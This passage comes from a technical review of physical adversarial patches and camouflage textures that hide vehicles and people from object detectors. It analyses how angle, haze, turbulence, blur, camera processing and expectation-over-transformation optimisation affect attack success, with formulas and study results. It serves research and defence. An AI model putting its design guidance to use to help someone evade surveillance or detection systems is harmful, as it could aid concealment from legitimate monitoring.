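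A rough calculation from the altitude results suggests that the loss of pixels could account for most of the decline. At 35 degrees, a roof has as many pixels as it would from directly overhead at 1.35 times the altitude. Multiplying the midpoint of each of the four altitude bands by 1.35, then averaging the near-vertical success rates found at those new altitudes, predicts an ASR of 7% to 8%, and the measured rate was 7.4%. The match may be partly luck, because it rests on few successes and few vehicles. Separating the two causes would require optimising a second patch on oblique views and testing both patches at the same angles.

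Other segmentation networks on which the patch had a substantial effect, such as DeepLabv3 and FCN-R50, showed a similar decline. The failure rates of the four detectors, however, stayed between 0% and 11% at every angle and overlapped the rates for the unoptimised design. At 65 degrees, RetinaNet missed 5.5% of vehicles with the optimised patch and 5.4% with the unoptimised one. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that these curves show no resolvable dependence on angle. As with altitude, the attack was too weak on these detectors to lose much strength, so the flat curves aren't evidence that a patch can fool a detector equally well from the side. The photographs of printed patches on toy cars don't test the effect of angle either, because they were all taken from almost directly above.

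### Turning a printed patch

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) compared the effects of turning real patches in front of a camera indoors with those of rotating patches digitally. The researchers pointed a 720p webcam at a small group of everyday objects, including a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They printed two kinds of patch on ordinary paper. One, designed against the detector YOLOv3, was meant to suppress every detection from anywhere in the scene. The other, designed against YOLOv5, was meant to hide a single object that it partly covered.

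Each patch was rotated about three axes. Rotation about the x or y axis tilts the patch away from the camera and foreshortens it. Rotation about the z axis turns it in the plane of the image, like a steering wheel. The scene-wide patch kept working at tilts of up to about 40 degrees, but it stopped working when turned more than 20 degrees about the z axis, even though its optimisation had included random rotations. The digital version worked over the same range of angles, and its effect there was stronger.

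For an overhead camera, rotation in the image plane corresponds to the vehicle's heading. A roof patch that tolerated only 20 degrees of rotation either way would work for one ninth of all headings, so an attacker who wants to hide a moving vehicle from above has to optimise the pattern for every heading.

The table shows how confident YOLOv5 was about four objects when Schack and colleagues tilted the second patch about the y axis.

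| Object | No patch | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (picture) | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Cup | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

At a tilt of 30 degrees the patch still substantially affected all four objects, but at 60 degrees it had lost most of its effect. Something besides foreshortening must also matter, because tilts of −60 and 60 degrees foreshorten a patch equally, yet the cup scored 0.66 at one and 0.14 at the other. Differences in how light fell on the paper, or in which part of the cup the patch covered, might account for the gap. This patch also tolerated in-plane rotation better than the scene-wide one, and the bottle stayed hidden at every rotation up to 60 degrees.

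Rotation was fairly easy to simulate digitally, but coloured light was much harder. In one comparison under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 on the real scene with the patch, but 0.14 on the closest digital simulation. A simulation can therefore reproduce the geometry accurately and still overstate the attack's effect. The angles are mostly of historical interest because they come from one indoor scene and two older detectors.

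### Curved bodies and hidden surfaces

On a curved body, different parts of a pattern face the camera at different angles. On an upright cylinder, such as a fuel tank or, roughly, a person's torso, a narrow vertical strip at an angle $\phi$ from the point nearest the camera appears at $\cos\phi$ times its actual width. The middle third of the visible half of the surface therefore fills half of the cylinder's width in the image, while each outermost sixth fills less than 7%.

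Suppose a patch covers 60 degrees of a cylinder's circumference and faces the camera. If the cylinder turns by 60 degrees, the patch appears half as wide. At 90 degrees it appears 13% as wide as it did at first, and at 120 degrees it disappears. A flat patch also appears half as wide at 60 degrees, but it disappears at 90.

A change of posture can also hide a pattern. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, dressed virtual people in eight optimised patterns and rendered them from 18 camera positions in each of 20 scenes. Without the patterns, the detector Faster R-CNN recognised standing people 98% of the time, walking people 95% and sitting people 98%. With them, the rates fell to 7%, 4% and 46%. The patterns were much less effective on seated people because the pose partly hid some of the patterns. Natural images printed in the same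 places left recognition at 93% or more in all three poses, so the optimised designs caused the failures.

### Textures for every side of an object

A full-surface texture suits an attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be. The optimisation starts from a 3D model of the vehicle and a texture map, a flat image that assigns a colour to each point on the model's surface, much like an unfolded paper cut-out. Rendering software draws the textured vehicle from a randomly chosen direction and places it on a background. The detector then scores the picture, and the gradient passes back through the renderer to the texture map. Parts of the surface that the camera couldn't see receive no correction in that round, but over many rounds every side gets its turn. In symbols, the attacker looks for

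$$T^{*} = \arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[L\big(D(R(M, T, v))\big)\big],$$

where $M$ is the 3D model, $T$ the texture, $v$ the viewpoint, $R$ the renderer, $D$ the detector and $L$ the score to push down. $\mathbb{E}_v$ means the average over the sampled viewpoints.

This works only if gradients can pass through the renderer, which ordinary graphics software doesn't allow. CAMOU, an early camouflage for vehicles, avoided the problem by training a second network to approximate the detector's responses. Huang, Gao and colleagues used no 3D model and instead stretched, cropped and tilted flat patterns and pasted them into photographs.

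Their test on cars used two full-size vehicles, a Volvo XC60 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. They left the windows, lights and tyres uncovered so that the cars could be driven. In 120 photographs from 8 to 12 m away, Faster R-CNN recognised 24% of the patterned cars, compared with all of the plain ones. The photographs covered angles from −45 to 45 degrees, a quarter of the circle around a car. In their tests on people, the patterns became less effective at larger angles and distances.

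Later work made the renderer differentiable, so that gradients can pass through it. *FCA* (2021), short for Full-coverage Camouflage Attack, used such a renderer to optimise a texture for the whole body of a car, and placed the rendered car in photorealistic simulated scenes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) credits FCA with overcoming the weakness of patches under partial occlusion and at long distances. DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA continued this work between 2022 and 2024. DTA and RAUCA aimed to reproduce light and surroundings more faithfully during optimisation, and ACTIVE aimed for one texture that would fit different vehicles.

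A full wrap is expensive to make and fit, so researchers often test these designs on scale-model cars, which lack the panel gaps and wear of a real vehicle.

### Full coverage from overhead

In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory measured how much practical restrictions weaken such an attack. They optimised each texture to work on many car models and against three detectors at once, using images with a resolution of 12.5 cm per pixel. They computed the textures with a simple differentiable renderer, then tested them in that renderer and in Blender, which simulates light more realistically. The table gives the share of detected cars that each texture hid, minus any cars that the detectors found only because of the texture.

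| Texture | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| 15 cm squares | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows and similar areas left bare | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| 15 cm squares in five set colours, windows bare | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random colours, no restrictions | 0.9% | 16.3% |

At this resolution, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers only about 36 by 14 pixels. The unrestricted texture still did far better than random colours, which is evidence that a full-surface design can do more than ordinary paint even with few pixels. Using 15 cm squares made the texture only slightly less effective, as expected when each square is about the size of one image pixel.

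The detectors in this test were easier targets than a working military system would be. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues had trained them on synthetic images, and the detectors' average precision on real overhead photographs was only about 50% to 63%. The attacker also had full access to the detectors. The results depend on the renderer as well. After the switch to Blender, the unrestricted texture lost about 26 percentage points and random colours gained 15, so the advantage of optimisation shrank from 95 points to 54.

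Recent work aims to close this gap. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) pairs a renderer that supplies gradients with one that simulates light accurately. *R-PGA* (2026) builds the scene from Gaussian splats, small translucent blobs of colour that together reproduce a photographed object, and makes the lighting adjustable. More realistic lighting should help a texture still work on a real vehicle, but it does not increase the number of pixels in which the camera captures that texture.

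*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a shirt and trousers designed to hide people from drones. It samples viewpoints from every direction around the body, but only at elevations of 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal (72 to 88 degrees off-nadir). At these elevations, a drone 50 m away horizontally would be at most about 16 m higher than the person, so its camera would see the body almost entirely from the side. In digital tests, the clothing hid 93% of people from Faster R-CNN when the optimisation included several image sizes, compared with 59% when it didn't.

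Yan and colleagues also printed the clothes and used a drone to film someone wearing them. They report high success rates but give neither the drone's height nor its distance. They also counted every missed frame as a success, with no matching film of the same person in ordinary clothes. The test therefore can't show how many of the misses the pattern caused, or whether the pattern would work from overhead.

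### Real vehicles and conflicting views

The usual 3D model is a clean, closed and empty vehicle, but a real vehicle has parts that no pattern can cover. In the table above, leaving the windows uncovered weakened the unrestricted texture by 20 points in the simple renderer and 26 in Blender. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also judged that applying *FCA*, DTA and ACTIVE would require special equipment, partly because an intricate design has to fit an irregular surface exactly.

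A misplaced seam matters more at higher resolution. If two sheets of vinyl meet 2 cm out of line, an overhead camera at 12.5 cm per pixel will barely register the error. For a surveillance camera with 0.8 milliradian pixels, each pixel covers 8 mm at a distance of 10 m, so the same error is two to three pixels wide. A design made of coarse blocks avoids much of this problem.

Moving parts cause larger errors. Wheels turn, doors open, and a tank's turret rotates separately from its hull, which breaks up any design that runs across both. A tarpaulin or a load of crates can cover most of a truck's upper surface, the part an overhead camera sees. Mud and dust replace the printed colours with the colour of the ground, which may help to hide the vehicle, but as ordinary camouflage. An attacker can include some of these changes in the optimisation, but the same texture then has to work under each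 of them.

Even on a clean vehicle, different views can require different textures. A dark square on the bonnet might lower the detector's score from the front but raise it from above. The optimisation then produces a colour that works tolerably well on average but may not be the best for either view. The attacker has more freedom with the left-hand doors, because they are visible only from the left. The roof is visible to every camera above it, so its design has to work upright, sideways and upside down, and at every degree of foreshortening.

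The task is much easier without this conflict, as *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) showed in a purely digital experiment. The colours of a virtual car changed with the viewing direction. From 80 overhead angles the car looked like the road, and YOLOv8 missed it in 78 of them. From 110 other angles it looked like a normal car, and YOLOv8 detected it in 80. Paint can't do this because, apart from glare and special finishes, it shows much the same colour from every side.

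## Haze, turbulence, motion blur and the camera's own processing

Range and viewing angle determine how many pixels a pattern covers, while the air, movement and the camera's software determine how much of its contrast those pixels record. The modulation transfer function (MTF) expresses most of these losses on a single scale, as the fraction of contrast that remains for stripes of a particular width. At an MTF of 0.5, a difference of 100 brightness levels between light and dark stripes becomes 50.

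### Haze

Haze scatters some of a surface's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatters light from the sky into it. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, simulate both effects with the equation

$$I(d) = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + I_{\mathrm{sky}}\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right),$$

where $I_0$ is the surface's brightness close up, $I_{\mathrm{sky}}$ the brightness of the sky behind it, $d$ the range and $\beta$ the density of the haze. The second term adds the same amount of light to a pattern's dark squares as to its light ones. The difference between them therefore shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$.

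Meteorologists often define visibility, $V$, as the range at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast against the horizon. Since $e^{-3.912} = 0.02$, this makes $\beta$ equal to $3.912/V$, and the fraction of contrast left at range $d$ is

$$\frac{C(d)}{C_0} = e^{-3.912\,d/V}.$$

At a visibility of 10 km, 0.68 of the contrast remains at 1 km and 0.14 at 5 km.

The formula does not include the width of the squares, so haze reduces the contrast of a metre-wide square as much as that of a 5 cm one, although thick fog also blurs the image somewhat. If the image had no noise, software could stretch the remaining contrast back to its original range.

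Real sensors add random noise to every pixel, and stretching the contrast amplifies that noise along with the pattern. Suppose two squares differ by 100 brightness levels close up and by 14 at 5 km, and the noise in each pixel is about 7 levels. The difference is only twice the noise if each square covers one pixel. If each covers 16 pixels, averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter, so the difference is eight times the noise. Haze therefore favours coarse patterns, even though it reduces the contrast of all patterns equally. The skylight it adds also increases the noise slightly, because the number of photons varies more when there is more light.

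The formula assumes the haze is equally dense along the whole path. Haze is usually thickest near the ground, so a camera looking straight down from 5 km loses less contrast than one looking 5 km along the ground.

### Turbulence

Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by slightly different amounts, which shifts parts of the image in different directions. These shifts make straight edges look wavy in a short exposure and average out into blur in a long one.

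The Fried parameter, $r_0$, expresses how severe this is. It is roughly the diameter beyond which a wider lens no longer makes long exposures sharper. The blur then has an angular width of about $\lambda/r_0$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light. For a target at a finite distance $L$,

$$r_0 = \left[0.423\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\right)^2 \int_0^L C_n^2(z)\left(\frac{z}{L}\right)^{5/3} dz\right]^{-3/5},$$

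where $z$ is the distance from the target and $C_n^2(z)$ the strength of the turbulence at that point.

For green light on a horizontal path near the ground, with a moderate daytime $C_n^2$ of $10^{-14}\ \mathrm{m}^{-2/3}$ along the whole path, $r_0$ is 4.1 cm at 1 km and 1.6 cm at 5 km. The blur at the target is then about 1.3 cm wide at 1 km and 18 cm at 5 km. At 5 km, the blur would barely show in images from the 50 mm camera used in the earlier range calculations, because each pixel covers 50 cm. With a 500 mm lens, each pixel covers 5 cm and the blur is 3.5 pixels wide. Turbulence may therefore become the limit on resolution when an operator uses a longer lens to make up for range.

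Turbulence blurs the image much less along a near-vertical path than along a horizontal one. The factor $(z/L)^{5/3}$ gives little weight to air close to the target, just as tracing paper obscures print less when it lies on the page than when held near the eye. The most turbulent air usually lies just above sun-warmed ground, which is next to the target when the camera is overhead. For a camera 5 km up, the lowest 100 m contributes about 1/34,000 as much to the integral as 5 km of the same air along a horizontal path. The air higher up adds to the blur, but it is usually calmer.

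No published study appears to have tested an adversarial pattern through turbulence; existing work covers only ordinary detection. *Object Recognition in Atmospheric Turbulence Scenes* (Hu and Anantrasirichai, 2022) gave Faster R-CNN filters that can shift to follow displaced features, which improved detection in artificially distorted images. *Augmentation of Atmospheric Turbulence Effects on Thermal Adapted Object Detection Models* (Uzun, Dursun and Akagündüz, 2022) found that training on simulated turbulence of varying severity improved detection in both distorted and clear thermal images. A defender can use such training to recover some of the detector's performance. An attacker could also include turbulence when optimising a pattern, but could use only the coarser detail that survives it.

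### Movement during the exposure

A camera that moves while its shutter is open smears the image along its direction of travel. If it looks straight down, the smear in pixels is

$$b = \frac{v\,t}{g},$$

where $v$ is the ground speed, $t$ the exposure time and $g$ the ground sample distance. A drone flying at 20 m/s with a GSD of 0.056 m produces a smear of 0.7 pixel at an exposure of 1/500 s and 7 pixels at 1/50 s. For stripes with $\nu$ cycles per pixel along the direction of travel, the fraction of contrast left is

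$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\nu b)}{\pi\nu b}\right|.$$

During a 1/50 s exposure the drone travels 40 cm, so motion blur erases stripe pairs 40 cm wide and leaves pairs 80 cm wide with 64% of their contrast. Stripes that run parallel to the flight path lose no contrast from this blur.

Motion blur depends on the camera's speed relative to the target. A truck that keeps pace with the drone stays sharp while the road around it blurs. Camera rotation also causes blur, and the amount does not depend on range. A camera with an IFOV of 0.1 milliradian, turning at 0.01 radian per second (about half a degree per second), smears the image by 2 pixels during a 1/50 s exposure. A stabilised mount or a shorter exposure reduces this blur, but a shorter exposure also collects less light, which makes noise more prominent.

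Tests on moving vehicles suggest that patches can survive some movement. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filmed cars from a building about 40 m high. The researchers divided a car's average objectness score with a printed roof patch by its average score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For a grey car, the ratio was 0.34 when moving and 0.25 when parked. For a white car, it was 0.29 both when moving and when parked in the sun, and 0.20 when parked in the shade. A car travelling at 10 m/s would move only 2 cm during a 1/500 s exposure, so the footage may have contained little blur. Changes in light or position could explain the somewhat weaker effect on moving cars.

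*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested printed patches under motion blur on palm-sized model cars. The patches still lowered the confidence of two models to 0.11 and 0.23, while a detector trained to resist patches kept a confidence of 0.59.

A pattern can depend on blur to work. *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch that stays harmless until the attacker sends the camera a physical signal that distorts its image. Ordinary distortion must therefore not trigger the patch, and the blur sampled from a car driven at 40 to 60 km/h was slight. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed that computed blur that looks natural can mislead a network even when there is no patch in the scene. A motion test therefore needs matching footage of the target without the pattern.

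### How the losses multiply

For stripes of a given width, the MTFs of the separate stages multiply:

$$M_{\mathrm{total}}(\nu) = M_{\mathrm{lens}}(\nu)\,M_{\mathrm{pixel}}(\nu)\,M_{\mathrm{motion}}(\nu)\,M_{\mathrm{turbulence}}(\nu).$$

Haze also reduces contrast, by the same factor for stripes of every width. In this example, a camera with a flawless 500 mm lens, 100 mm in diameter, and pixels 0.005 mm wide is pointed horizontally at a truck 5 km away, through the turbulence described above and at a visibility of 10 km. The truck crosses the view at 10 m/s, so its image smears by 2 pixels during the 1/100 s exposure. The table shows how much contrast remains in vertical stripes on the truck's side.

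| Cause of loss | Stripe pairs 0.2 m wide | Stripe pairs 1 m wide |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Averaging within pixels | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Motion | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Turbulence | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Haze | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All together | 0.004 | 0.11 |

A difference of 100 brightness levels shrinks to 0.4 levels in the narrow stripes and 11 in the wide ones. Each pair of narrow stripes spans four pixels, so the sensor could easily have recorded them in clear, still air. The turbulence figures are for long exposures. In a single frame at 1/100 s, turbulence would warp the narrow stripes but might leave 10% to 30% of their contrast. After the other losses, no more than about 2 levels would remain.

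The truck's outline is even coarser than the pattern, and only haze degrades it much, so the detector can still find the truck after the pattern has stopped working. Schack and colleagues digitally blurred an indoor scene with and without their patch. Under heavy blur, the detector scored about the same on both versions, and the patch lowered the score only when the image retained enough detail.

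### From the sensor to the network

Most colour cameras record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and software estimates the other two values from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). In the usual layout, every second pixel in every second row records red, and likewise for blue. The finest red or blue stripes the sensor can record reliably are therefore twice as wide as they would be if every pixel recorded that colour. Finer coloured detail can turn grey or produce false colours. To prevent this, many cameras have a slightly blurring filter in front of the sensor, which removes more of the pattern's fine detail.

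The camera then adjusts colours and brightness, smooths out noise and sharpens edges, which also strengthens any remaining noise. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores the finest variations within each block least accurately. It also often halves the colour resolution in each direction. If software then shrinks the frame for the network by skipping pixels without averaging them first, fine stripes can reappear as broad false ones.

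Overexposure can make an adversarial pattern completely ineffective. Schack and colleagues fixed a webcam's exposure and brightened the room. Once the bright parts of the image reached the sensor's maximum value, the detector performed as well as it did without the patch. Brightening the image digitally did not have this effect, and dimming the real scene made little difference to how well the patch worked.

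The same printed patch can succeed with one camera and fail with another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed people carrying patches with two conventional cameras and four phones. They took 20 pictures of each patch with each camera and ran YOLOv5 on them. The table gives attack success rates.

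| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch by Thys and colleagues' method | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New patch, no simulated camera | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch, random camera settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| New patch, worst-case camera settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

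For the last two rows, Wei and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a camera's processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. When the settings were chosen at random during optimisation, the average was 68%, no better than the 70% achieved without the simulated camera. The average rose when one optimisation changed the settings to weaken the patch while another changed the patch to overcome them. Each cell covers only 20 pictures, so differences of 10 or 15 points between cameras mean little, but the older method's results are clearly low and variable, and those in the last row are clearly high.

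Camera processing did not consistently weaken patches in Wei and colleagues' digital tests, although they describe it as a natural defence. Most of the patches succeeded more often under four simulated sets of camera settings than without processing. The success rate for random noise also rose, from 7% to between 9% and 15%, so the processing itself probably made people slightly harder to detect. JPEG compression lowered the success rate of the strongest printed patch only from 96% to 93%. It raised the rate for the other two new patches from about 70% to about 90%, and it is unclear why.

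An attacker who knows the camera can also exploit its optics or image processing. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports attacks tailored to one camera that made the classifier give the intended wrong label more than 90% of the time. The attacks did not fool the same classifier when it received images from other cameras, so a change of camera or software could defeat them.

### Designing a pattern for the air and the camera

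Cheng and colleagues tested whether simulating these losses makes a pattern work at longer range. They printed 45 pictures, photographed them from 4 to 40 m away over several days, and used the photographs to fit a model with 15 adjustable values. The model applies the haze equation, then the blur of the filter and the sensor, then the camera's adjustments such as sharpening and contrast. Its error in reproducing distant photographs stayed about the same at every range, whereas the error from only shrinking the image grew by nearly half.

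Each test subject held a 72 by 50 cm printed patch at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. A patch optimised with simple shrinking hid people from YOLOv5 22% of the time on average. Adding the model raised this to 65%, and changing how the optimisation handled coarse and fine detail raised it to 74%. A random pattern hid them 5% of the time. With two other phone cameras, the final patch reached 68% and 72%.

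Haze probably contributed little to the improvement. At a visibility of 10 km, it removes less than 2% of the contrast over 41 m, so the more likely cause is better simulation of the camera's blur and processing. The result supports simulating the camera, but doesn't show that a pattern can work through kilometres of hazy air.

The same study also tested clothing, with the control that the walking test in *AdvSerial* lacked. Seen from the front and back over the same distances, clothing optimised with the model hid people 76% of the time on average, compared with 37% for an earlier adversarial design. Ordinary clothes and clothes with a random pattern hid almost nobody. A pattern that covers the body can therefore work over tens of metres, at distances where the detector still reliably finds ordinary pedestrians. Beyond about 41 m, the detectors became unreliable even without a pattern.

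### Optimising with simulated weather

Woo and Lee took a less physical approach, randomly altering the images while optimising patches against a YOLOv3 car detector. They brightened or darkened the images, added snow, rain or fog, shifted the colours towards autumn, or left the weather unchanged. They compared these patches with others optimised without the weather effects, both on ordinary test images and on images with simulated weather.

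The main measure was the average objectness reduction, which is the percentage by which a patch lowers a car's objectness score, averaged over all detected cars. A stronger attack gives a higher objectness reduction and a lower mAP. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the patch optimised without weather and the second is for the patch optimised with weather.

| Patch position | Test images | Objectness reduction | mAP |
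|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | ordinary | 72.59% → 53.76% | 5.98 → 4.10 |
| Roof | weather | 64.09% → 54.44% | 7.07 → 6.38 |
| Around the car | ordinary | 85.51% → 79.37% | 7.46 → 4.93 |
| Around the car | weather | 78.02% → 71.80% | 9.52 → 6.57 |
| Both sides | ordinary | 67.43% → 66.46% | 10.85 → 5.54 |
| Both sides | weather | 62.43% → 59.36% | 13.50 → 12.28 |

Woo and Lee conclude that weather training doesn't help and may weaken the attack, and they suggest that such varied conditions make the optimisation less stable. Du and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion using the same measure. But the conclusion depends on the metric, because mAP was lower with weather training in all six comparisons, which indicates a stronger attack.

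Ranking patches by average score reduction can give a different order from ranking them by average precision. For example, a detector might score two cars at 0.90 each without a patch and produce a false alarm at 0.44. One patch lowers the cars' scores to 0.45 and 0.05, an average reduction of 72%. One car still ranks above the false alarm, so average precision is (1 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.83. Another patch lowers both scores to 0.42, a reduction of 53%, but both cars now rank below the false alarm, so average precision falls to (0.5 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.58.

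False alarms can also lower average precision. In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, a patch called T-SEA made the detector produce many extra boxes. T-SEA reduced average precision to 21 and hid 45% of people. Their own patch hid 54% but reduced average precision only to 38. Counting the cars that Woo and Lee's detector missed at a fixed threshold would show which training method hides more cars.

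Much of the fall in mAP came simply from covering the roof. On ordinary images, the detector's mAP was 56.22 without a patch and 20.01 with a random patch on the roof, a drop about 70% as large as the one the optimised patches caused. Simulated weather alone reduced mAP to 34.15.

The simulated fog also differed from haze over a long path. It consisted of translucent white circles followed by a blur, and it did not vary with the distance between camera and car. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether an attacker would benefit from simulating the loss of contrast over several kilometres of air.

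## How expectation over transformation builds a robust pattern

Expectation over transformation (EOT) prepares a pattern for views that the attacker cannot predict. The attacker improves the pattern's average effect over many randomly simulated views, rather than its effect on one image. The method came out of a dispute in 2017 about whether a printed pattern could still work when the distance or angle changed.

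### The stop-sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the patterns of the time could not reliably fool a detector across different distances and angles. They photographed stop signs from a car and computed patterns against the YOLO detector for 100 of the photographs. They used the single-step method behind the panda example, a version with many smaller steps, and L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that searched for a small change that would fool the detector. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 m, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-size sign.

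The table gives the share of signs that each kind of pattern hid from the detector. It counts only signs whose unaltered prints the detector found at the same distance.

| Method | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 22% | 18% |
| Many small steps | 68% | 14% |
| L-BFGS | 49% | 7% |

The percentages match counts out of 65 signs at 0.5 m and 28 at 1.5 m. The 1.5 m sample is small, but the drops for the two stronger methods are far too large to be due to chance.

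Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints, though still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it as a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

Patterns may not always weaken with distance. For another 30 photographs, Lu and colleagues computed patterns against a classifier, and these patterns were coarser. The single-step version hid 30% of the signs from YOLO at 0.5 m but 78% at 1.5 m. The second figure is based on only nine signs, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Their explanation, that coarser changes remain visible from farther away, is still plausible.

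Lu and colleagues had not optimised any of these patterns for a changing view. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, replied a week later that this was the problem. He altered a photograph of a cat so that the classifier Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the image by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". When he optimised the alteration over random changes of size, one image fooled the classifier at every size he wanted.

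*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) compared three ways of trying to make a classifier label an image of a cat as an "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5 times. Ordinary optimisation worked only at the original size. Optimising for five fixed zooms worked at those five but failed in between. Drawing zooms at random during the optimisation worked over the whole range. Printed copies also kept fooling the classifier when photographed with a phone from several distances and angles, although the paper gave no success rate for the prints.

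### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok extended the method to solid objects in a later version of the paper. They optimised the surface colours of 3D models of a turtle and a baseball so that a classifier would label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso from any side. They then 3D-printed both objects in colour and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it.

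| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

When the turtle did not pass for a rifle, the classifier often chose a related label such as "revolver" or "holster".

The simulated views included every rotation of the object, and the brightness ranged from half to twice the original. Each colour channel also varied by up to 30%, to allow for the 3D printer's poor colour reproduction. But the camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a difference of 20%. The turtle is therefore strong evidence that a pattern can work from many angles, but weak evidence that it can work over a wide range of distances.

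### Classifiers, detectors and moving cars

In the sceptics' second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had used to test their altered stop signs. The signs had fooled a classifier in most video frames, but both detectors found them about as well as ordinary ones.

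Their main explanation was that the classifier had received close crops of the sign, resized to 32 × 32 pixels. A sign 200 pixels wide and one 50 pixels wide both end up 32 pixels wide, so cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of a slanted view. A detector has to find the sign on its own, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern also has to work despite small shifts in its position within the box.

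The same objection applies to the turtle, because the network it fooled was also a classifier. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Researchers soon produced such patterns, including the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues.

Their argument about moving cars has held up better. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined five attacks on stop-sign detection, which succeeded about 45% of the time on average against the detectors alone. None made a self-driving system run a stop sign at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. The car's tracking software therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

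### The objective

Let $p$ be the pattern and $t$ one transformation, meaning everything that happens to the pattern in one particular view, such as shrinking, tilting and dimming. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of such transformations and looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(t(p))\big].$$

$J$ measures how well the attack works in one view, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over views drawn from $T$. For the turtle, $J$ was the log of the probability that the classifier assigned to "rifle". For a pattern that hides a vehicle, $J$ could be the negative of the detector's highest score for that vehicle. Athalye and Sutskever also required the altered image to stay close to the original, whereas a printed patch usually only has to use colours the printer can produce.

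### One step of the optimisation

The attacker repeats five operations, usually thousands of times.

1. Draw a batch of random views from $T$. For the turtle, a batch contained 40 poses.
2. Apply each transformation to the current pattern and place the result in a scene.
3. Run the network on each picture and compute $J$.
4. Trace the gradient of $J$ back through the network and the transformation to the pattern, then average it over the batch.
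5. Change the pattern slightly in the direction of the average gradient, and bring any colour outside the permitted range back inside it.

The fourth operation works only if the transformation is differentiable, so that a small change in the pattern produces a small, calculable change in the picture. For a fixed camera position, Athalye and colleagues wrote the rendered picture as

$$t(p) = M_t\,p + b_t,$$

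where $b_t$ is the part of the picture that does not depend on the pattern, and the matrix $M_t$ lists how much each texel contributes to each pixel. Going backwards, the same weights distribute the gradient. If a pixel is the average of four texels, each of the four receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient.

### Why random views work, and why variety adds noise

The set of possible views is infinite, so the attacker cannot compute the true average. A batch of $n$ random views gives the estimate

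$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_p J(t_i(p)).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors have no preferred direction and cancel over many batches. The reason is that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[J(t(p))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_p J(t(p))\big].$$

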